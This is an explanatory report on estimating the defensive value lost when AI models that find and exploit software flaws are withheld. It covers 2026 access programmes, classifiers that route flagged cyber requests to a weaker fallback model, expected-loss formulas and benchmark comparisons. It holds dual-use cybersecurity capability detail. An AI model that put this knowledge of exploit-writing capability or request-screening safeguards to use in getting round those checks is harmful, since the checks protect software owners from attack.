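# Measuring the defensive value lost when vulnerability-finding AI models are withheld

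## What withholding a vulnerability-finding model means

Some AI models can read a program's code, find errors that would let an attacker break in, and write code that exploits them. During 2026 the companies that build the strongest models restricted who could use them, and for part of June the US government did so too. Restriction slows criminals and hostile states, but it also leaves hospitals, software firms and volunteer programmers without a tool that would have found flaws in their own systems. Some of those flaws will stay in place until an attacker finds them. The defensive value lost is the expected losses from attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model but did not prevent without it. Anyone judging a restriction has to estimate that loss and compare it with the attacker uplift, the extra harm attackers could do with the model beyond what they can do with the tools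 they already have.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a software error that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. Most start as ordinary mistakes. For example, a programmer may forget to check the length of an incoming message, and the program works for years because no honest user sends one of the wrong length. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, among other things. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

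Anthropic found both with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A model by itself only reads and writes text, so researchers who want it to search a large program place it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks the results. A good harness can greatly affect what a model finds, and a developer can withhold either the harness or the model.

The next step after discovery is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. The finder then privately tells the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, and publishes the details only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed, often 90 days. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch, and the flaw usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities.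 Machines that run the software remain exposed until their owners install the patch, and some owners never do.

Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is slow, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls these steps the new bottleneck in security. If that is right, counting the flaws a withheld model would have found overstates what defenders lose, because many of those findings would have waited to be dealt with. But this correction has limits, because many of the firms with access to Mythos Preview also used it to write patches and to check new code before release.

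An attacker can act at any of these stages, but to do damage they need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Publishing a flaw helps attackers because it shows them where to look while many machines are still unpatched. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found in testing that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public is called a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to prepare. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. The "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" it announced in April 2026 were therefore flaws unknown to the developers, and the figure does not show how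 many of them attackers were using.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

To find a flaw, a person or a model has to work out what a program will do with input its author never expected. Attackers and maintainers both need that knowledge, whether to break in or to write a fix. Working exploits also help defenders because they show that a flaw is real, so a maintainer with hundreds of reports to sort has good reason to start with those that include one. Firms also hire penetration testers to attack their systems and see how far an intruder would get.

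OpenAI's tests of its security model GPT-6 Cyber show that the same results can help both defenders and attackers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel's maintainers can use the Linux exploits to identify urgent repairs, but an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine could use them to take complete control of it.

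Many flaws are easy to spot but very hard to exploit, so the software developer O'Shei (2026) goes too far in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* by claiming that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. Defenders and attackers also have separate tasks, since defenders must repair the program without breaking it and attackers must move through a network unnoticed. But finding and proving flaws is similar enough for both that a request to look for vulnerabilities in a given package reads the same whoever sends it. A model developer who wants to help only one side must therefore find out who is asking or control what the model outputs.

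### The forms of withholding

Withholding, in the broad sense, is any restriction that keeps a model's security abilities from people who would otherwise use them. In its simplest form, the developer keeps the model inside the company. Defenders elsewhere then benefit only from the flaws the developer itself finds and reports.

In 2026, developers more commonly used vetted access, which they give only to approved organisations or professionals. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, must prove their identity, describe their security work and accept that the company stores their traffic to monitor it for misuse. Even approved users may not use the models for certain acts, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

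A developer can also release the model to the public and block its use for security work. Anthropic did this in June with Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the vetted Claude Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and pass any cybersecurity request they detect to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave Reuters the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a package, teiss reported. Fable 5 declines the request and Opus 4.8 answers it. The student loses only the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model, meaning the strongest one still obtainable. The same is true for a defender who is denied access in any other way.

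Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including people writing reports or analysing spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifiers affect a security team. Anthropic stated in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

A middle option between vetting and blocking is to give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that, since August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot ask for an exploit. This recovers part of the defensive value lost under the other restrictions, though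 it doesn't help a tester who needs to demonstrate a break-in.

A government order can override all of these arrangements. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including defenders it had already vetted (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

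Developers can withhold findings as well as models. When Anthropic announced its first results in April, it published only a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a text that does not reveal the text but lets anyone check later that it existed and has not changed. The company promised to publish the details once a fix was in place. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it affects defenders differently from withholding a model. The maintainer can start on a fix at once, but the owners of affected machines cannot yet take their own precautions, such as switching off the faulty feature. The harm from this delay is small if the maintainer is quick, and it grows with every week that the fix takes.

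### Who could use Mythos-class models in 2026

Anthropic calls models at or above the level of Mythos Preview "Mythos-class". It announced the first of them on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected defenders access to it. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and all of them could scan both their own code and open-source code. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it was announced.

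The launch terms included up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

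On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). These included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. Anthropic chose organisations on which many others depend, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. This count understates the programme's reach, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone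 who installs the update benefits.

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. On 9 June it judged its new classifiers robust enough, released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5. How long a model stays withheld can therefore depend on the developer's own assessment of its safeguards, which outsiders had little chance of predicting in this case. The export controls then made both models unavailable within days. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July.

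Access widened again on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants through three tiers of vetted access, the lowest of which admits individuals as well as organisations. The current models date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model in two versions, a public one with strong safeguards and one for vetted organisations. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price, so access to the vetted version depends on approval rather than a higher price. For the public version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that most applications still send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, the same fallback as in June.

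OpenAI has built a parallel system called Daybreak. By August it had two levels, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*: Daybreak Blue for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks and other advanced work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of that level to follow within weeks. Google, according to Shao, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program. A defender turned away by one company can therefore apply to another, which reduces the defensive value lost through any single refusal.

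### The reason for withholding and the objection to it

Anthropic withheld the model to give the maintainers of the most important software time to find and fix its flaws before many other companies had Mythos-class models, possibly without safeguards. In June, it expected that to happen within 6 to 12 months. Three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded in a joint report described by CyberScoop that attackers with AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

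Critics reply that the head start goes to the wrong people or to too few people. O'Shei points out that large companies depend on open-source projects whose independent maintainers have no corporate security budget but will still face automated attacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) also criticizes the power this gives two AI companies, which now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

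The point about maintainers has been somewhat weaker since October. Individual maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, and on 8 October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). But the lowest tier does not cover exploit development, and a volunteer who works on a project in the evenings still has to apply, read the results and write the patches.

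## A formula for the defensive value lost

Withholding a model costs defenders something on every flaw that they would have found or fixed sooner with it, so an estimate can start from a single flaw. Let L be the loss if attackers exploit the flaw, p₀ the probability that they do so when defenders lack the model, and p₁ the probability when defenders have it. The defensive value lost on that flaw is

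L × (p₀ − p₁)

A flaw adds nothing to the defensive value lost if attackers would never have found it, however serious it is, because both probabilities are zero. The same is true if defenders would have fixed it just as early without the model.

### One flaw in numbers

Suppose a company would install a fix 60 days earlier with the model than without it. Attackers do not yet know about the flaw, and they find it at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. This means that their chance of finding it is the same every week and that they would need ten years on average. If they find it before the fix is in place, they do $50 million of damage. The chance that they find it during the extra 60 days is

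1 − exp(−0.1 × 60/365) ≈ 1.6%

Here exp(−0.1 × 60/365) is the chance that 60 days pass without a discovery. Multiplying 1.6% by $50 million gives about $0.8 million, the company's average loss from not having the model.

For delays this short, the loss is almost proportional to each input, so halving the delay to 30 days roughly halves the loss. The loss depends heavily on the attackers' rate, which is the hardest input to observe. It is about $0.08 million at a rate of 0.01 a year and about $7.6 million at a rate of one a year.

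### Adding up the flaws

The total loss, D, is the sum of L × (p₀ − p₁) over all flaws. Nobody can estimate two probabilities for each flaw that is still undiscovered, so in practice an analyst has to work with averages:

D ≈ N × f × u × a × L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Valid flaws that defenders would find with the model and would miss, or find later, without it |
| f | Share of those flaws that maintainers fix |
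| u | Share of affected systems whose owners install the fix |
| a | Chance that attackers find and use a flaw during the extra time it stays open |
| L | Average loss per exploited flaw |

In the one-flaw example, f and u were both 1. If maintainers fixed only 60% of such findings and owners updated only 70% of the machines, one more finding would be worth about $0.34 million instead of $0.8 million.

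Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the terms are unrelated, which is doubtful. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that the flaws left unfixed are not a random sample. Teams make the easy repairs first, and the harder ones tend to involve mistakes in a product's basic design, on which many other parts depend. Fixing sixty flaws out of a hundred may therefore remove much less than 60% of the danger. Sistany concedes an exception for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Those in code that handles files from strangers are usually easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes memory errors as the kind of flaw that AI finds most easily, so the formula may need less correction for flaws found by AI than for others.

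The estimate can also be too low if a and L are high for the same flaws, because it multiplies their averages. This would happen if attackers find severe flaws more often than minor ones, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports independent finders did in Chromium and Firefox.

Adding up flaws also assumes that an attacker who loses one flaw gives up. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of undiscovered flaws may be unlimited in practice. An attacker could then switch to another flaw and do the same damage, although switching takes time and money, and the new flaw may reach fewer machines. To account for this, L should include only the damage that attackers could not have done another way. If they could have done half of the damage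 another way, the $0.8 million becomes $0.4 million.

### Gross loss and net cost

D is a gross loss because it leaves out what withholding achieves. To get the net cost, subtract A, the attack losses that withholding prevents:

net cost = D − A

A positive result means withholding does more harm than good. To avoid counting anything twice, D has to be calculated using the tools attackers have during the restriction, and any speed they would gain from a release belongs in A.

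Suppose defenders need 90 days to install a fix for the same flaw without the model and 30 days with it, and a public release would double the attackers' rate from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. The chance of exploitation is 2.4% while the developer withholds the model from everyone. It would be 0.8% if only defenders had the model and 1.6% if both sides had it. The gross loss from withholding is the difference between 2.4% and 0.8%, or about $0.8 million. Withholding also prevents the rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, which is worth about $0.4 million, so the net cost is about $0.4 million.

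If the release tripled the attackers' rate, withholding would have no net cost, because defenders would be exposed for a third as long to attackers working three times as fast. If it quadrupled the rate, withholding would save about $0.4 million. For a single flaw, release helps only if the model shortens the exposure by a larger factor than it speeds up the attackers. On a machine that nobody updates, the exposure does not shorten, so release can only do harm.

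Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, provide a way to calculate A for attacks in general. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the same product for a world without AI, add up the differences, and scale the total by how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and downloadable weights possibly as more than 1. If public access would add $100 million a year in attack losses and vetted access a fifth of that, vetting prevents $80 million a year. The scaling factor is the weakest part of the calculation because their evidence is thinnest on how well restrictions work, and they describe all their parameter values as illustrative. Their equation, like those in other published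 risk models, has no term for what defenders gain.

A also depends on which attackers the restriction affects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a hostile state that has already built, stolen or downloaded an equally good model. Withholding does not reduce that state's capability, so it can prevent only attacks by less capable groups. Commey includes this case in a wider model that discounts future gains and losses.

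### What a temporary restriction loses

If a developer withholds a model for a year before releasing it, defenders can then find most of the flaws they would have found at the start. Their fixes come a year late, and their permanent loss is whatever attackers take during that year.

In the one-flaw example, a one-year delay gives attackers a 9.5% chance of finding the flaw, for an expected loss of $4.8 million. If the developer never released the model, no other tool found the flaw and the software stayed in use for ten years, the chance would be 63% and the expected loss about $32 million. The expected loss from the one-year delay is therefore about 15% of the loss from permanent restriction.

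That fraction can rise steeply if attackers speed up before the restriction ends. Suppose they obtain a comparable model after six months and their discovery rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. They then have a 26% chance of finding the flaw within the year, and the expected loss is $13 million, most of it from the second half of the year.

The delay can also last longer than the restriction, because when many defenders start scanning on the same day, maintainers receive a year's worth of reports at once and cannot fix them all immediately. Repairs also become more expensive with time. Sistany points out that a flaw found after a product has shipped must be fixed in every supported version, and customers must then upgrade.

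### Why the baseline is the next-best model

The probability p₀ refers to defenders who lack the withheld model but can still use other AI. Suppose the flaw would have stayed in place for another five years without any AI, but the next-best model finds it and defenders install the fix only 60 days later than they would have with the withheld model. The restriction then costs $0.8 million. Comparing the withheld model with no AI would give a loss of about $20 million, because that figure includes protection the next-best model already provides.

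This comparison comes from the debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging such a model by its marginal risk, meaning the misuse it adds beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. They proposed six steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

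Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had other tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it crashes, and there was no known case of attackers successfully automating the search with an open model. The method still applies, but the judgment is out of date because it was made in February 2024, more than two years before Mythos Preview. It also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Vetted access preserves that advantage for approved defenders, but those turned away may lose it.

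Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework ignores the opportunity cost of not releasing a model and offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. D is an estimate of the security part of that cost. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the available alternatives.

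The choice of baseline made a large difference in April 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. A defender who could use that other model may have lost little without Mythos, at least if the test tasks resemble the search for flaws in real code. The baseline also differs between users. Mosk compares the firms in Project Glasswing mainly with Chinese firms. Anthropic bars Chinese firms from its models, but they could use Chinese models, so the comparison measures the value of Mythos Preview over weaker AI tools rather than the value of AI as such.

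When several developers withhold similar models, their separate estimates can't be added to get the total loss. If one company refuses a defender, the defender can turn to another with an equally good model. If both restrict access, defenders fall back on a third, weaker model and lose the whole difference in value. The two restrictions together could therefore cause a large loss, even if each would cause almost none while the other company's model stayed available.

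D and A also need the same baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures attackers' gains against a world with little or no AI, as Anterola and colleagues do. That baseline is sensible for estimating the total harm from AI in cybercrime. But if D is measured against the next-best model, subtracting such a figure from it would credit the restriction with preventing attacks that criminals can already carry out using other models.

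*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that if developers compare each new model only with existing ones, many small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody approved. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. It is a good reason to track the total risk as well, and perhaps to limit it. The defensive value lost by withholding a particular model still depends on what people can use instead.

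### Why counts of flaws mislead

Developers like to report N, the number of flaws a model found, but it is only one of five terms, and a is usually small. Among all the publicly disclosed flaws that Mosk studied, attackers exploited about 1% within two or three months of publication. Before Project Glasswing began, the share exploited within two months was 1.8% for the large firms that take part in it. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports that fewer than 6% of flaws are ever exploited.

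These shares describe flaws after publication, when attackers can read about them and many owners have already installed a fix. They are therefore not direct estimates of a, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw while it was still secret. Still, the low shares make it likely that most findings prevent no attack and a few prevent very expensive ones, so a model that finds ten flaws in widely used firewalls may be worth more than one that finds a thousand in programs nobody attacks.

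A count of new flaws also leaves out the benefit of fixing known ones faster. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and abused login details in 22%. It adds that known flaws and late patches remain central to such attacks, and that AI may help defenders most by shortening repair times. A model that writes a good patch for a known flaw reduces p₁ without adding to the count of new flaws.

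Finally, a model finds some flaws that people would have found anyway. Mosk estimates that after the Glasswing firms got access, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and more in other companies' software. N should therefore exclude findings that replace human ones, and D should include the benefit to the other companies.

### Terms that can be negative

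Finding a flaw can make things worse. Rescorla set out the reason in 2004, in a cost model for a single flaw (Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*). Publishing a flaw with its fix exposes everyone who is slow to update. Keeping quiet costs nothing if attackers never find the flaw. If they do find it, they first exploit it in secret, and the public attacks follow once the flaw becomes known. Publication therefore reduces the expected losses only if

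p × (secret losses + public losses) > public losses

where p is the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own. Take secret losses of $40 million and public losses of $10 million, which together make up the $50 million of the earlier example. Publication then pays only if p is above 20%. With attackers finding the flaw at 0.1 a year and two years of use left in the software, p is 18%, and publishing makes the expected loss about $0.9 million higher. With five years left, p is 39% and publishing saves nearly $10 million. In the 60-day example this problem hardly arises, because the flaw becomes public in either case and only the date changes.

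Rescorla doubted that publication was worthwhile, because the data from around 2000 did not clearly show that finding flaws was reducing the number left. He also noted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for publication and that faster attack tools would weaken it. Both have since arrived, so whether publication does more good than harm now depends on the product. It is more likely to do so for a browser that updates itself overnight than for a factory controller that its owner never patches.

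A large number of findings can also overwhelm the people who handle them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery up to ten times faster. Once reports arrived faster than staff could deal with them, serious flaws waited behind minor ones and attackers took over more of the network. The mechanism is plausible, but the simulation cannot show how large the effect is. In Faghani's equations, only known, unfixed flaws put a system at risk, so faster discovery without faster repair was bound to increase the simulated risk.

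A backlog creates another risk even if staff handle it in the right order. Sistany describes a company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws as more useful to an attacker than its source code, because the flaws have already been found and checked. If an intruder steals that list, the flaws on it can be more likely to be exploited with the model than without it, in which case they reduce D.

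## How many more flaws the withheld model finds than the next best one

The first term of the formula, N, is the number of extra valid flaws that the withheld model finds. The largest discovery tests of late 2026 left out Mythos-class models, so an estimate of N has to combine partners' reports, tests of related skills and comparisons among public models.

### What a fair comparison requires

Subtracting the public model's total from the withheld model's can understate N, the number of flaws that only the withheld model finds. Suppose the withheld model finds 100 flaws and the public model finds 60, but only 40 are the same. Defenders with both models would find 120 flaws, 60 more than with the public model alone, so N is 60 rather than 40.

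Both models should search the same version of the same program, because a model that searches after repairs has fewer flaws left to find. They also need equally good harnesses and equal budgets. The budgets should be equal in money rather than tokens, to reflect what a defender without the withheld model could have done instead. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, so the same money would run Opus 4.6 for five times as long. Whoever checks the reports should not know which model wrote them. The flaws should also be absent from the training data, because a model could otherwise reproduce a published description.

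Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested seven public models with a similar design. Each model searched twelve parts of the Windows kernel with the same disassembler and debugger, no internet access and three million tokens of output per part. It had to submit a program that crashed Windows, and the researchers' system replayed each crash on fresh virtual machines before counting it. An AI judge then removed duplicates and rejected reports that gave the wrong cause. From the dates of Microsoft's fixes, Kim and colleagues concluded that at most 11% of the findings could have come from training data. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness, but the replays limited how far it could favour its own reports, and people corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts.

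### Counts from Mozilla and Cloudflare

The best-known evidence for a large N comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as over ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* gives that earlier number as 22. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

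The tenfold ratio overstates what the model alone contributed, because Mozilla also changed how it searched between the two counts. The 22 flaws came from a two-week engagement, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla then built its own harness, which ran many searches in parallel, each on a single file, and tested every suspected flaw by trying to trigger it. Mozilla first ran this harness with Opus 4.6 and found many unknown flaws before it had Mythos Preview, but it published no count of them. It credits both better models and better harnesses for its results.

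Mozilla's figures for the whole of April give a slightly better comparison. It fixed 423 security flaws that month. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. Those 111 were split roughly evenly between Mythos Preview, other models in the same harness, and older methods. That makes about 308 flaws from Mythos Preview and about 37 from the other models. But Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, and other models had already searched parts of the code.

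Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Several other partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. None of these figures shows what the same teams would have found with a public model and the same budget. The partners also had free usage credits, so some of the increase may reflect more searching.

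In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, by contrast, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several other AI scanners. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already caught nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. That is plausible, but curl is small and among the most heavily audited programs, so few organisations should expect their own code to be as clean.

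### Exploit tests and simulated attacks

Benchmarks show a clearer lead for Mythos Preview, but most of them measure something other than discovery. On ExploitBench it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Mosk. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the test gives the model a description of the flaw and scores how far the model gets towards running its own code. Anthropic notes that every language model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, and that the models differed in what they could do next. The scores therefore measure exploit writing and are little help in estimating N.

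The UK AI Security Institute tested a broader range of attack skills. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which made it look almost equal to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says this is partly because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

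Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached no such conclusion about discovering flaws, because it could not tell how many more Mythos Preview would find on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

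Exploit writing can still affect N, since a working exploit rules out a false alarm. However, the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview and called it "extremely powerful for source code audits" but "less powerful, at validating exploits", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

### Reproducing Mythos findings with public models

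Several security firms argued in April that finding the flaws Anthropic had published as examples did not require a restricted model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had presented as a leading result. All eight found the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of eight models fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which was harder, and another labeled the code safe.

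Fort, who founded AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws, acknowledges that this did not test searching a whole program. The models were given the right function and an explanation of where its input came from. Mythos Preview had also found that function among tens of thousands of files.

The models also gave false alarms. After a reader raised the point, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the broken and repaired versions. When a model flags both versions, its answer doesn't help a maintainer tell whether the function is flawed.

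Fort's second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, addressed much of this criticism. AISLE built a simple scanner that gives every file to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws and then has the model challenge its own answers. On the complete file with the FreeBSD flaw, the default model, GPT-5.4-nano, found the flaw in two of three runs, and it did not report the flaw in any of three runs on the repaired file. AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the model's own checks, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed another bug and prepared a fix. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

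This shows that cheap public models can find unknown flaws in a large program without being told where to look, but not that they find as many as Mythos Preview. AISLE left most of the surviving suspicions unreviewed, so nobody knows how many were real. Fort also expected this scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system. The full system does better. By AISLE's count, it and Anthropic each had three published FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle, but that compares the two companies' whole efforts, including staff and budgets, rather than two models.

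Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, in an open-source harness. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw three times, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, although both came near the right code.

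Vidoc, which also sells security tools, told the models which file to search but let each model divide the file into sections, so it gave them less help than AISLE's first test did. It published no count of false alarms. Vidoc put the cost at under $30 a file. That isn't directly comparable with the $20,000 or so that Anthropic spent on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, because those runs also found several dozen other flaws and Anthropic did not know in advance which file mattered.

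The security expert Bruce Schneier went further than either firm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws "just not true." He offered no test of his own, and neither reproduction supports so strong a statement. Mythos Preview had found all five of the flaws in Vidoc's test, and the public models failed on two of them. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withheld the underlying data is better founded. Over 99% of the findings were undisclosed at launch, so outsiders could test only the examples that Anthropic had chosen to publish.

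### What the harness contributes

The AISLE and Vidoc results depend heavily on the software around the model, called the harness. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an extreme case in which a very small model searched a program with nine planted flaws. With a full harness, including pattern matching and hand-written test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those components, the model could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers had refined the harness against these same nine flaws, and the system relied mostly on conventional tools, so the result is weak evidence about other programs. But it shows that a whole system's score can be almost no guide to the model's own ability.

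Larger models need less detailed instructions. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models on a working program of about 150 files, first with a bare request to find flaws and then with detailed instructions on what to look for and how to avoid false alarms. The average number of confirmed flaws per run rose from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model, but only from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5. False alarms also rose from 13% to 28% of GLM-5.1's reports. Each setting had only two runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

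If this pattern holds for Mythos-class models, comparing models in poor harnesses overstates the withheld model's value to a well-equipped defender. Good harnesses have also become easier to get. In 2025, entrants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated security systems, found 18 real flaws in open-source software and most of the planted ones. In May 2026, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the harness it used with Mythos Preview, for use with public models.

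Good tools still help strong models with hard tasks, such as finding flaws in programs that come without source code. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol reported 67% fewer flaws without its disassembler server, which let it read and search the compiled Windows code.

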